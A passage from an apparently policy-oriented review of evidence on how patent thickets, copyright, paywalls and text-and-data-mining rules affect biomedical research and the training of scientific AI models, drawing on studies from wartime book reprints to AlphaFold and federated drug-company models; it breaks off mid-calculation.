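For *Effects of Research Tool Patents and Licensing on Biomedical Innovation*, Walsh, Arora and Cohen (2003) interviewed 70 lawyers, managers and scientists, most of them from ten drug companies, 15 biotechnology firms and six universities. Of the 55 who discussed whether projects had ended because several patent owners failed to agree, 54 could not name one. If patents often stopped research, more of these people should have been able to name such a project.

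Drug developers needed fewer licences than the number of patents suggested. A first search for a drug project might find hundreds of patents, but lawyers usually had to deal seriously with no more than a dozen, and typically with none. In most cases, total royalties for research tools were 1–5% of a drug's sales. Golden Rice, a crop engineered to contain a precursor of vitamin A, involved as many as 70 patents and other rights spread over 31 institutions. The project still went ahead, and after about a year of negotiation the companies licensed these rights for free in poor countries. They had little to lose there, so the case may not be typical.

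Researchers also avoided licences by inventing around patents, using free public tools, challenging patents in court and, often, infringing them in the belief that research should be exempt. Companies rarely objected to infringement by universities, because academic work made their technology more valuable and a lawsuit would have looked bad. One university administrator had overseen 50 faculty members for 15 years, and none had ever reported receiving a letter about infringement.

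In a 2005 survey of academic biomedical scientists, Walsh, Charlene Cho and Cohen found that only about 5% regularly checked for patents that might affect their research, and almost none had delayed a project because of one. By contrast, nearly one in five requests to other laboratories for materials failed. This fits the evidence from Celera and the mice, since a scientist can ignore a patent but can't work with a cell line that a colleague refuses to send.

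Diagnostic testing was the main exception. Walsh and colleagues describe a survey in which 25% of laboratory physicians said they had given up a test because of patents. Another survey covered 119 laboratories that could test for hemochromatosis, a disease in which the body stores too much iron. Of these, 26% had not developed the test and 4% had abandoned it, in part because of a patent. Hospitals charge for such tests, so patent owners treat the hospitals as competitors. Yet about half of the diagnostic laboratories in a related study also used their results for research. A university that releases an AI tool to outsiders could face the same problem, since owners may stop tolerating research once it resembles a rival product.

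Restrictions on database access were harder to get around than patents. Access to the gene database of the company Incyte would have cost one small biotechnology firm several times its annual budget. The firm used public databases instead, which its manager considered workable but second best. Drug companies that could pay often thought the price fair. One of their scientists estimated that a doctorate that had taken nearly five years could have been finished in about six months with the new technology.

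The interviews leave out projects that nobody started, the same problem Paul David raised about scientific databases. Walsh and colleagues reply that researchers cannot foresee and avoid all trouble, because at the start of a project they do not know which tools they will need or which pending patent applications will be granted. If failed negotiations were common, some projects would have begun and then stopped halfway, like the empty shops Heller described in Moscow.

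This is a good answer for patents but a much weaker one for closed data, because a scientist can see a paywall or read a library contract before starting and so avoid the trouble entirely.

### Patent thickets and pools

Patent thickets can do harm even if every negotiation succeeds, because somebody has to search for the patents and pay for the licences. More than a third of the people Walsh and colleagues interviewed said that patents on research tools caused delays and added costs. An executive at one biotechnology firm said that about a third of its projects had to wait while lawyers negotiated licences and similar agreements. If a patent owner sued, each side could expect to pay between $1 million and $10 million.

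Large companies coped easily with the ordinary costs. Figures from a lawyer at one drug company implied that checking other firms' patents and negotiating over them cost about $2 million a year. At another large firm, the same work took roughly a thousandth of the research budget. But small firms and university laboratories told Walsh and colleagues that some tools were too expensive.

The best evidence on whether patent thickets keep firms out of a market comes from software. Iain Cockburn and Megan MacGarvie studied 27 types of software product between 1990 and 2004. They found that having 10% more patents in a market was associated with 3 to 8% fewer firms entering it, after allowing for demand and competition. Firms with relevant patents of their own were more likely to enter, perhaps because they had something to trade. The association may not be causal, and fewer new firms do not necessarily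 mean less innovation, but the study supports the worry that many separate rights favour companies that already hold some.

In semiconductors, companies deal with this by licensing large numbers of patents to one another. In early radio, by contrast, a dispute among patent owners lasted about ten years, until the US Navy helped create RCA in 1919. The Wright brothers' refusal to license their patent held back American aviation, according to a history that Walsh and colleagues cite. By the end of the First World War, building a modern plane required so many licences that the government had to arrange automatic cross-licensing through a patent pool, in which owners make their patents available together on agreed terms.

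Patent pools reduce the number of negotiations, but they do not always encourage invention. The economists Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser studied pools in 20 American industries in the 1930s, when the government enforced competition law less strictly. Patenting fell by about 14% after a pool formed, and the decline was concentrated in fields where the pool had combined competing technologies. Companies that shared income from competing technologies had less reason to improve on each other's inventions. This adds to the case for pooling measurements that a model has to combine, rather than having one body license all journals.

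About a third of those interviewed objected to exclusive control of a single drug target (a protein in the body that a drug might act on), which is a separate problem from thickets. Drug companies have different collections of chemicals, so if only one company may work on a target, a useful compound in another's collection may never be tried. A patent pool would not help if the target's one owner refused to join, just as pooling articles would not help if a publisher kept its articles for its own AI tool.

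### Redirected research and ignored patents

Research on restricted material can fall without science as a whole slowing down. Suppose that 100 teams would have studied Celera's genes, but its terms put off 25 of them. Research on those genes falls by 25%, whatever the 25 teams do instead. If they do nothing else, science loses all of their work. If they study other genes, it loses only the difference in value between the projects they would have chosen and the ones they carried out.

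The measured effect can also be too large when researchers move to other genes. Teams that leave Celera's genes may start working on the genes used for comparison, which widens the gap between the two groups. Heidi Williams acknowledges that some of the 20 to 30% effect may reflect researchers moving elsewhere. The same problem affects the studies of mice and of papers whose findings were patented. None of these studies shows how much total research was lost.

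How much researchers lose by changing direction depends on their alternatives. Several people in the drug industry told Walsh and colleagues that changing direction did little harm because there were so many promising targets. One research manager had "more targets than we have chemists to work on them." A scientist studying a disease caused by one gene has no such choice. An AI developer is in a similar position if the measurements required for a model exist in only one closed database.

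The patent studies could also understate how harmful restrictions would be for AI. Gene patents may have had so little effect partly because people ignored them. About a third of the industry respondents said they would probably go ahead despite a rival's patent on a research tool or even a compound, provided they could protect their own drug. University scientists who ignored a patent could usually find everything they needed in a published paper, and the patent's owner seldom found out or cared.

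Closed papers are harder to use without permission than patented inventions, because a paywall withholds the file itself from scientists without a subscription. A large AI developer may be able to get the files anyway, but its money makes it an attractive target for a lawsuit, as Anthropic's settlement over pirated books showed. University groups have less money to lose, but they depend on their library's contract. If a publisher detects bulk downloading, it can suspend access for the whole campus, a risk few chemists would want to take.

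## Evidence from copyright, prices and data-mining rules

Paywalls keep scientists from reading the text, so studies of books, images and data-mining rules are more relevant to the question about AI than studies of patents. The most careful of these studies examines science books whose copyrights the American government seized from German owners during the Second World War.

### German science books in wartime America

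In July 1942 President Roosevelt ordered the confiscation of German-owned copyrights on more than 100,000 titles, according to NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018). Under the Book Republication Program, American publishers could then bid for six-month licences to print exact copies of the books. When a licence ran out, the government could offer the book again, so no publisher had a lasting monopoly.

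The reprinted science books cost 25% less on average than the German originals, and some cost far less. The German publisher Springer had charged $2,000 for a set of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry, and American publishers sold the reprint for $400. Most American scientists could read German at the time, so they did not need translations.

In *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, the economists Biasi and Moser (2018) examined how cheaper books affected research. They tracked citations made between 1920 and 1970 to 283 of the chemistry and mathematics books. To account for the enormous growth of American science over those years, they compared citations from English-language authors with citations to the same book from authors writing in other languages. Most of the English-language authors worked in the United States and could use the reprints, while few of the others could. In a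 research brief for the Cato Institute, Biasi and Moser report that citations from English-language authors rose by an additional 80% after 1942.

English-language science may have been growing faster than the rest anyway. To allow for this, Biasi and Moser added Swiss books on similar topics that had earlier drawn similar numbers of citations. Switzerland was neutral, so its publishers kept their American copyrights and their high prices. The preferred estimate combines the two comparisons. In simplified form:

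effect = (growth in English-language citations ÷ growth in other citations, for German books) ÷ (the same ratio for Swiss books)

As an invented example, suppose English-language citations to the German books doubled while other citations to them rose by 10%. For the Swiss books, suppose English-language citations rose by 20% and other citations by 10%. The German ratio is 2.0/1.1, or 1.82, and the Swiss ratio is 1.2/1.1, or 1.09. Dividing the German ratio by the Swiss ratio gives 1.67, an increase of 67%, which is also Biasi and Moser's actual estimate.

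Scientists at poorer institutions gained the most. A catalogue of American library holdings in 1956 shows that the reprints reached libraries that could not have paid the German prices, whereas few libraries outside Yale, Harvard, the University of Illinois and the public systems of New York and Chicago held the Swiss books. Scientists within 25 miles of a reprinted book began to cite it more than those farther away, and areas within 25 miles of a copy produced almost 0.8 more mathematics doctorates a year after 1942 than before. Patents that drew on the books rose by 15%. Biasi and Moser do not treat the geographic pattern as proof of cause, because libraries chose what to buy. However, citations near and far had followed similar trends before the programme.

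Each 10% fall in a book's price was associated with about 43% more citations. The response was 88% larger in mathematics than in chemistry, where researchers needed laboratories as well as books. The 43% figure looks too high to be the effect of price alone. Applied to the average price fall of 25%, it would imply that citations more than doubled, well above the 67% increase that Biasi and Moser estimate for the programme as a whole. Publishers may have cut prices most on the books they expected to sell best, which would inflate the figure.

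All these figures come from the 2018 working paper and summaries of it. The published version, *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2021), also uses two methods and concludes that weaker copyright led to more follow-on research, mainly by lowering the cost of access for scientists at less affluent institutions. Its abstract gives no percentages, and the final estimates may differ from these.

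As with Celera's genes, some of the increase may be research that shifted from elsewhere, since a chemist who bought a cheap German reprint might have cited a Swiss book less. The extra patents and doctorates suggest that more than citation habits changed. The effect was also slow, as Stanford's library cards for 127 of the books show loans peaking around 1955, about 13 years after the programme began.

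The programme lowered book prices but did not make books free, and publishers still needed a licence. It is therefore closer to compulsory licensing, in which an owner must allow use in return for a fee, than to the copyright exceptions that open-access advocates want. Studies of free journal articles examine something closer to what the advocates propose, but they are less convincing. Free articles get more citations, but Biasi and Moser note that even basic controls for article quality reduce the difference.

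### Free satellite images

Landsat, a series of American satellites, has produced the longest record of the Earth's surface from space. The government charged for the images until 2008, when the US Geological Survey put them online for free. Downloads rose substantially, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*.

Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, examined how lower prices and looser sharing limits for Landsat satellite images affected academic research. They matched about 24,000 publications by more than 34,000 authors to almost 3,000 study locations. They found that better access substantially increased the quantity and quality of research using the images. It particularly helped scientists with fewer resources to enter the field, and the research became more diverse.

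Scientists at poorer institutions thus gained from cheap data as well as cheap books. The Landsat result is also more directly relevant to specialised AI models than the book result, because the images are measurements, and an article cannot replace an image of a particular forest in 1990.

Taxpayers had already paid for the satellites, so free access did not threaten the supply of new images. A company that launches its own satellites and depends on image sales could not give its archive away on the same terms. The result supports opening publicly funded data more than it supports overriding private owners.

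### Countries that require consent for data mining

Cheaper books and images helped people who wanted to read or study them. Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2021), in *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research*, looked instead at rules on analysis by computer. They found 18,441 research articles on data mining from 42 large economies between 1993 and 2014. For each year, they calculated the share of each country's articles that were about data mining.

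They then classed each country by whether academics with lawful access to a work could mine it without asking the owner. They relied on statutes, legal commentary and court rulings, and often had to guess how a judge would rule. A preliminary version from 2015, *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining*, gives the averages.

| Mining without the owner's consent | Examples | Country-years | Data-mining articles per 1,000 |
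|---|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | Most EU countries, Switzerland, Russia, Brazil | 528 | 0.54 |
| Probably not allowed | Australia, India, Thailand | 162 | 0.67 |
| Probably allowed | United States, Taiwan from 2003, Israel from 2008 | 71 | 1.64 |
| Allowed | Japan from 2010, United Kingdom in 2014 | 6 | 0.60 |

Countries that probably allowed mining published about three times as large a share of data-mining articles as those that required consent. The gap remained after Handke and colleagues adjusted for income, population, the rule of law and total research output. In their 2021 article, they also adjusted for broadband access and again found significantly less data mining where researchers need consent. They received no external funding for that article.

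If copyright law discouraged European researchers from data mining, its effect should have been greater where people obeyed copyright and courts enforced it. Among countries that required consent for mining, those with a stronger rule of law should therefore have had less mining. Handke and colleagues found this pattern, which is harder to attribute to a general lack of interest in computing.

In the 2015 version, the pattern also appeared in countries that probably allowed mining, which makes it less persuasive because those countries would have had no ban to enforce. A one-point rise in the rule-of-law index was associated with about 0.64 fewer data-mining articles per thousand in countries that required consent, and about 0.60 fewer in the permissive countries. Handke and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups and inferred that enforcement did not matter in the permissive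 ones. But the relationship may be much the same in both groups, in which case something other than copyright could be producing it. The fuller analysis in the 2021 article may have resolved this.

Other differences between countries could also explain the main result. The United States was in the permissive group throughout and was already exceptionally strong in computer science. Handke and colleagues list factors they could not measure, including research funding aimed at data mining, academic culture and the age of researchers. Few countries changed their laws during the period, so the study mostly compares different countries rather than the same country before and after a change.

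The outcome measure is also rough, because Handke and colleagues counted articles that used the exact phrase "data mining", including work on methods. Some of those researchers would have analysed hospital records or sensor readings, which didn't require a publisher's consent. The count also leaves out researchers who mined journal articles but called it something else. Because the measure is a share of all articles, a higher figure may partly reflect scientists switching to data mining from other work.

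### Tests of the Japanese, British and European exceptions

A better test would compare the same country before and after it let researchers mine without permission. The 2015 data contain only six country-years in which such a rule applied, five from Japan and one from Britain. Their average of 0.60 is barely above that of the countries that required consent. Handke and colleagues rightly consider six observations too few for a statistical test, and the new rules had little time to take effect. Still, the best evidence for a benefit comes from countries like the United States, whose law was flexible but uncertain, rather than from those that had passed an explicit exception.

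The EU later adopted its research exception, so academics in most of the countries that Handke and colleagues classed as "not allowed" can now mine what they can lawfully read. If copyright had been limiting data-mining research in those countries, their share of it should have risen relative to countries whose rules stayed the same. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, or a similar one for Japan's broader 2018 exception.

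The closest substitute is a wider comparison of countries, *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Peukert, 2025). The paper sorts countries into three groups by how broad their copyright exceptions are and compares their AI publications, open-source projects, patents and new companies. In an article for CEPA, a policy institute, Peukert reports that permissive countries produced 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures a month than restrictive ones, after adjusting for income, population and research spending.

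Peukert put the United Kingdom in the most permissive group, alongside the United States and Japan. But UK law allows mining without permission only for non-commercial research, while patents and new companies are mostly commercial. Moving the UK to the middle group, with most of the EU, could change the estimates. Causation might also be reversed, since a country with a large AI industry has more companies asking for a permissive law.

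Peukert (2025) is more cautious in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a later analysis for the European Parliament. There, research output, patents and new ventures grew about 0.5% faster in the permissive countries, but Peukert calls the link a correlation and says it is difficult to separate copyright from other differences between countries.

Other reports reuse the 38% and 32% figures, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. In *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation*, Douzenis cites them to support a comparison of seven Asia-Pacific economies by the consultancy Oxford Economics. Singapore has the most flexible copyright rules of the seven and strong AI research, while Australia has the least flexible rules and modest results. Douzenis accepts that many factors contribute to Australia's position. Seven economies are too few to separate the effect of copyright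 from that of investment or talent.

Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) draws on the experience of public and open-source AI developers to trace copyright problems from the collection of training data to the design of models. Such accounts can show where developers get stuck, which national totals cannot, but they do not measure how much research a country loses.

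### Industry forecasts

Technology companies have funded much larger estimates of the value of text and data mining (TDM) exceptions. Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025) puts the cost to Britain of having no commercial exception at £1.0 billion to £2.0 billion of investment in 2025 alone. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, commissioned the study.

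Most of the total comes from AI investment. Europe Economics expected worldwide AI investment of $320 billion in 2025 and assumed that a commercial exception would let Britain keep its usual 2% share. In a survey of 500 people in the British AI industry, the average estimate was that 67.5% of the tasks involved relied on public data that might be under copyright. Multiplying these figures gives $4.3 billion of British investment that depends on such data. The same calculation for 2024 gives $3.2 billion.

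Europe Economics then assumed that, without an exception, this investment would stay at $3.2 billion or fall by 40% to $1.9 billion. The 40% also comes from the survey, which asked how much AI work would stay in Britain if companies could not train on public data without legal risk. The respondents had an obvious interest in the answer. The lower estimate of the gap, $1.1 billion, comes entirely from assuming that British investment would not grow at all during a year of rapid global growth. If it had grown half as fast as the world's, the gap would be about half as large.

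Scientific and academic research accounts for $195 million of the shortfall. Europe Economics assumed that 7.5% of research spending depends on data mining, and that this part would grow by 3% with a commercial exception and not at all without one. It offered no evidence that copyright would stop the growth, and acknowledged that academic research is more likely to benefit from Britain's existing non-commercial exception. Pharmaceutical research accounts for another $31 million, based on similar reasoning.

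These are also losses to Britain rather than to science. If a company trains its model in California instead of London, investment in Britain falls, but a chemist in either place may be able to use the model.

The European forecast is far larger. *The TDM equation* (Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen, 2026) estimates that restricting commercial mining would put €600 billion a year at risk in the EU. CCIA Europe and Google commissioned the study from Implement Consulting Group. Google has a direct interest because Elsevier and other publishers are suing it over training data.

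The study covers only Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive, not Article 3, the research exception that universities rely on. Its total therefore does not measure the value of letting academics mine the literature. The study estimates the cost of making the current commercial rules stricter, whereas the British study estimates the gain from introducing such rules.

| Part of the European estimate | € billion a year | Main assumption |
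|---|---|---|
| Less powerful AI | 275 | Lower scores after removing copyrighted material carry over to work across the economy |
| Slower adoption | 175 | Stricter rules delay the use of AI by one year |
| Lost research and development | 90 | Weaker models and the one-year delay both reduce companies' gains |
| Less AI production in Europe | 60 | European developers lose sales because they have less data |

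The largest part of the estimate depends heavily on one experiment, in which a model did much worse on a reasoning test after developers filtered its fine-tuning data by licence. Thelle and colleagues acknowledge that the same filtering made almost no difference on simpler tasks. To turn test scores into hundreds of billions of euros, they have to assume that companies across Europe would have weaker models, although the best models come from American developers who train under American law. A foreign developer might keep a model out of Europe because of stricter rules, but the study includes no estimate of how likely this is.

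Thelle and colleagues chose the one-year delay themselves. Their evidence of earlier delays concerns European regulation in general, including privacy law, so it does not isolate the effect of copyright. Their starting figure is also generous. They expect AI adoption to add €1.2 trillion a year, or about 8% of GDP, to the EU economy after a decade. This is equivalent to productivity growth of 0.8% a year, but their own estimate falls to about 0.35% after allowing for the older technologies that AI would replace. The value at risk from slower adoption and weaker models would presumably fall too.

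As a scientific example of what commercial mining can do, the study cites BenevolentAI, a company that used software to analyse the biomedical literature and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. The example is evidence that mining is valuable, but BenevolentAI was based in London and made the discovery in early 2020, when Britain had no copyright exception for commercial mining.

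### From reading and mining to training

The wartime reprints helped scientists because each library needed its own copy. A developer needs only one copy of a paper to train a model, which scientists everywhere can then use. Cheaper journal subscriptions may therefore matter less for training than permission to share the trained model. A university that can't afford a publisher's whole collection could still use a model that a richer university trained on that collection, unless the richer university's library contract forbids releasing it.

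Retrieval is more like reading, because it depends on access to particular papers and, under the newer licences, somebody pays for every use. The finding that poorer institutions gain most from lower prices should therefore apply well to retrieval. The larger effect in mathematics should too, because researchers who work mainly from the literature have fewer other costs than those who run a laboratory.

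Data mining is legally closest to training, since both require copying whole works for computer analysis. But a chemist who mines papers for synthesis conditions loses every measurement in the closed papers, while a general language model can often do without those measurements, so the mining studies could overstate how much restrictions harm a general model. The studies are a better guide for a specialised model trained on measurements extracted from papers.

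None of this research measures how free use affects the supply of new work. The German books were written before the 1942 confiscation, and the Landsat archive already existed when access improved, so neither change could have discouraged their creation. Peukert therefore distinguishes the stock of existing works from the flow of new ones. Four studies of stock-photo sites suggest how AI can affect the flow. In one, contributors to Unsplash uploaded about 20% fewer images after the site released its collection for commercial AI use, and the new images were less varied.

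The evidence on photographers applies poorly to journal authors, who seldom earn anything from their papers, but better to databases that depend on access fees. In Peukert's economic model, which counts both the loss of new works and the gain from access, the best policy is usually a compulsory licence at a rate set by a public authority. The European opt-out rule that Thelle and colleagues want to keep ranks last, because it lets owners withdraw existing works and pays nobody to create new ones. Peukert would treat non-commercial research separately, letting scientists use the material freely and contribute to creators' pay only if they later commercialise the results.

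## What scientific AI loses when papers and data are closed

The studies of books, images and data mining concern human researchers. A few experiments have tested AI systems, for example by training the same model with and without certain text. None compared a model trained on the paywalled literature with an otherwise identical model trained without it, so they measure the loss only indirectly.

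### How much of the literature is open

About half of new scientific papers are free to read in some form. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 46 to 50%, based on estimates published between 2018 and 2024, and reports large differences between fields.

| Field | Papers free to read |
|---|---|
| Astronomy, tropical medicine, fertility research | Over 80% |
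| Biomedicine, computational biology | About 50–55% |
| Pharmacy, chemical engineering | Under 10% |

The highest and lowest figures date from 2018 and are probably too low now, because more funders require open access. The ranking of the fields is more likely to still hold than the exact percentages.

Weidener and colleagues work for bio.xyz, the company that built Deep Research, a system of AI agents that search the literature, analyse data and suggest hypotheses. The system reads only open papers because licences for access by software cost too much. Its fast mode uses titles, abstracts and citations, while its deep mode also downloads full papers where it can. Abstracts are usually free, so such a system can normally find out that a closed paper exists, but it cannot look up a dose in the paper's tables.

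The open half is also a biased sample. Journals in the Nature and Cell groups charge authors roughly €9,500 to €11,400 to make a paper open, so some of the most influential work stays behind subscriptions. About 80% of the articles published with such author fees come from researchers in high-income countries.

### A search test that did not measure paywalls

To support their concern, Weidener and colleagues write that AI tools limited to open access found 39.5% of the relevant studies, against 94.5% for traditional searches. The percentages are correct, but the study they come from did not test the effect of open access.

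*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) examined a single tool, the subscription-based Elicit Pro, in February and March 2025. Lau and Golder gave Elicit the question from each of four recent health reviews and counted how many of the eligible studies it included.

| Review | Eligible studies | Included by Elicit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
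| Harms of vaping in young people | 58 | 16 | 27.6% |
| Value for money of British physical activity programmes | 51 | 13 | 25.5% |
| Drugs that widen blood vessels, in fertility treatment | 52 | 36 | 69.2% |
| Breast reconstruction after mastectomy | 45 | 16 | 35.6% |

The average of the four shares is 39.5%. The 94.5% for the original reviews is somewhat inflated, because the list of eligible studies contains only the studies the original reviewers included and 11 more that Elicit found, so it omits any that both missed.

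Elicit searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 126 million papers. It picks the 500 whose titles and abstracts seem most relevant, then screens them against the review's criteria. Across the four reviews, it left out 125 studies that the original reviewers had included. It found but rejected 34 of these and never found the other 91. Of those 91, 76 were in the index, and 51 of the 76 were open access. In the physical activity review, where Elicit did worst, every missed study in the index was open access. Lau and Golder therefore blame Elicit's search rather than a lack of access.

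Paywalls might have had a small effect on the screening. Elicit rejected some studies because it could not confirm details such as the participants' ages, which the full text could have provided. Lau and Golder do not report how many of the rejected studies were closed.

Elicit has also changed since then. Its maker now advertises that it can screen up to 40,000 records and retrieve full texts automatically, and says that it keeps 97% of eligible studies when screening abstracts and 99.5% when screening full texts. These figures apply to studies the tool has already found, so they don't measure how many it would miss in a search. A proper test of how paywalls affect the tool would run it on the same questions with and without a university's subscriptions.

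### Models trained only on openly licensed text

A developer can avoid most copyright disputes by training only on works that are out of copyright or carry a licence allowing any use, but few images clearly qualify. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, found that fewer than 0.01% of the images in LAION-5B, a very large public collection, were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. Filtering by licence also made the collection severely biased. Letting owners opt out distorted it less than requiring permission in advance.

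Openly licensed text is much more plentiful, especially in science. It probably has a similar bias, since a corpus of open papers would contain plenty of astronomy and little chemical engineering. Many papers that anyone can read in full also lack an open licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, could therefore include only the abstracts of many papers on the preprint server arXiv.

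Kandpal and colleagues then trained identical small models on equal amounts of text from several collections, so that differences in the scores came mainly from the text. FineWeb, a collection of web pages gathered without regard to licences, produced the best model on most tests. But the openly licensed text produced the best model on the two tests closest to science, ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects). The open-text model was weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because its training text included few personal blogs and hobby sites.

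The main drawback of using only open text was its limited quantity. Kandpal and colleagues trained two larger 7-billion-parameter models, the first on one trillion tokens and the second on two trillion. The first beat models of the same size and training length on more than half the tests, and the second was competitive with Meta's Llama 2. But they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train the second model. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

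*Common Corpus*, a multilingual collection of about two trillion tokens, has the same limit. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) used it to train two small models that performed about as well as others of their size. They put the training corpora of recent large models at 14 to 36 trillion tokens.

They also found that less than 2% of the pages from FineWeb's largest sites overlapped with their own collection. Web crawlers often save the page with a paper's abstract but miss the PDF. Some developers could therefore add a good deal of science to their corpora without a change in the law.

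These experiments suggest that a model learns more science from open papers than from ordinary web pages. They do not show what paywalled papers would have added, because those papers were largely absent from both sides of the comparison. The experiments also relied on exam questions, which mostly cover facts that textbooks repeat.

### Websites that refuse AI crawlers

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, came closer to measuring the effect of a restriction. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site whose robots.txt file disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the full collection and one on the reduced collection.

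The average score on ten tests of general knowledge was 42.5 with the full collection and 42.8 without the refusing sites. Removing a further 1,158 news publishers left it at 42.6. Fan and colleagues think other sites had republished much of the missing content or reported the same facts.

The results were different for medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model trained without the refusing sites and trained it further, both with and without the health sites among them. Adding the health sites raised the model's score on PubMedQA, a set of questions based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on a test of scientific and public-health claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Both gains are small, but larger than the differences between runs that added unrelated material. The PubMedQA gain appeared in a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, but not in one that had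 trained on 90 billion.

Restoring mathematics and science sites did not improve the model's score on SciQ, whose questions come from school and introductory college textbooks. That fits the earlier point about substitutes, since many sources explain basic chemistry. The restored health pages, though, were public web pages, not paywalled journal articles. Original papers could matter more, and the results might differ for larger models.

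### Extracting facts from closed papers

Because copyright does not cover facts, researchers could try to publish a paper's facts without its text. *Project Alexandria* (Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this on a large scale. A language model would turn each paragraph of a paper into a "knowledge unit", a structured record of the things the paragraph describes, their properties and their relationships. For example, the record for a paragraph about the Moon's history gives the Moon's closest distance from the Earth as 259,000 km. The project would then delete the paper and publish only the records.

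To measure what this loses, Schuhmann and colleagues had one AI model write multiple-choice questions about 4,000 abstracts and 200 full papers. Other models answered the questions with no text, with only the records, and with the original text. These are some of the results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash:

| Questions about | No text | Records only | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 42% | 93% | 97% |
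| Physics abstracts | 34% | 93% | 95% |
| Full medical papers | 47% | 82% | 94% |
| Full physics papers | 49% | 84% | 91% |

The loss was 2 to 4 percentage points for abstracts and 7 to 12 for full papers. Reading the full medical papers improved the score by 47 points, and reading the records improved it by 35, about three quarters as much. With two other models, the loss on full papers was 4 to 11 points.

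The loss could be greater in real research, because the questions covered single facts that a program could check, and the records store such facts best. Schuhmann and colleagues concede that proofs, diagrams and tables convert poorly, and a chemist looking for measurements often needs the tables. They argue that copyright mostly does not cover proofs or tables of results, so a project could publish these unchanged. The extracting model can also make mistakes, which they would let users correct, as on Wikipedia.

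Schuhmann and colleagues argue that German text-mining rules and American fair use both permit their plan to extract facts from papers into a free database. Their records share very few word sequences with the original abstracts, which strengthens the copyright argument. But whoever extracts the facts still needs lawful access to the papers, and a library contract may forbid the extraction. The ROSS ruling also weakens the fair use argument, because the database might compete with publishers' own research tools.

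### Open databases and protein models

Protein-structure prediction is the strongest example of how open data can help specialised models. The Protein Data Bank began in 1971 with seven structures, and journals and funders later required scientists to deposit new ones there. To train AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind could download about 170,000 structures without asking the laboratories that had determined them. The model won an international prediction contest by a wide margin in 2020.

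AlphaFold 2 relied just as heavily on public collections of protein sequences. Related proteins in different species usually fold into similar shapes. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as the proteins evolve, they probably touch once the protein folds, and AlphaFold uses these patterns to predict the shape. Its developers reported that accuracy fell substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences were available. Closing a sequence database could therefore have made predictions worse for proteins with few known relatives, even if every structure had stayed open.

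It is less clear how many of the structures AlphaFold needed. OpenFold, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold 2, still worked surprisingly well when its developers trained it on a small part of the archive, so an archive with some gaps might have been enough. But they started from a design that DeepMind had developed with all the data, and finding that design with much less data could have been harder.

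A model trained on open data may not itself be open. Weidener and colleagues point out that DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code six months after publishing the results, and that scientists must apply individually for the parameters, which they may use only for non-commercial work.

### What drug companies gained by pooling closed data

Drug companies keep most of their test results secret because the results would reveal what they are working on. Between 2019 and 2022, ten of them, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, trained models together in a European project called MELLODDY. They used federated learning, in which each company trains on its own computers and shares changes to the model's parameters instead of the data. In total, they trained on more than 2.6 billion measurements of more than 21 million compounds.

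The gains were modest. Compared with what each company could do using its own very large collection, the shared models were about 4% better at predicting whether a compound would be active in a test, and about 10% better at making confident predictions for new types of molecule. A university with only public data would probably gain more, but the project did not open the data to outsiders.

The result suggests that combining closed collections does not always bring a large improvement. How much a specialised model loses when data are closed depends on what data its developer already has. A company with millions of measurements may learn little from a competitor's, but the sequences that AlphaFold used for a rare protein might have been irreplaceable.

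### Who is held back

Scientific AI improved quickly through 2026 while owners of papers and data were adding restrictions, which is good evidence that closed papers have not halted the field. It is still weak evidence that the restrictions are harmless, because leading developers had often copied closed works already, as Anthropic did with its pirated books. Their models keep what they learned, and developers often use older models to help build new ones. Some of the most visible progress was also in mathematics, where closed papers are less of an obstacle because researchers post much of their work on free preprint servers.

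The leading laboratories therefore seem to lose the least. They can also pay for licences, defend lawsuits, and buy access for their AI agents where publishers offer it. A newcomer that obeys every restriction has to compete with models that may have learned from material it cannot use.

Access restrictions affect small firms and independent developers more directly. Bio.xyz limited its system to open papers because it could not afford access to closed ones, and Langlais and colleagues describe independent developers who lost finished work. The developer of GEITje, a Dutch language model, withdrew it after complaints about its training text. Hugging Face, a hosting site, removed MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems, after a copyright notice. Developers who publish their data are easier to challenge than companies that keep theirs secret, so copyright enforcement may fall hardest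 on the most open projects.

Universities differ widely in their access to journals. In 2008 Harvard had 98,900 journal subscriptions, while the best-funded research library in India had 10,600, according to figures cited by Schuhmann and colleagues. The gap has probably changed since, but a researcher without a subscription still cannot use a mining exception that requires lawful access. Richer universities can usually read the papers but have more trouble sharing what they build from them. Open Future lists data sharing among the main obstacles for open-source developers in the EU, along with uncertainty about which mining exception applies and the work of complying with opt-outs. It considers a statutory right to share as a solution.

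### How much closed papers could slow research

The effect on a whole project depends on how much of its time goes on reading. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that reading takes 20% of a project and closed access makes the reading take 50% longer:

increase in project time = 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%

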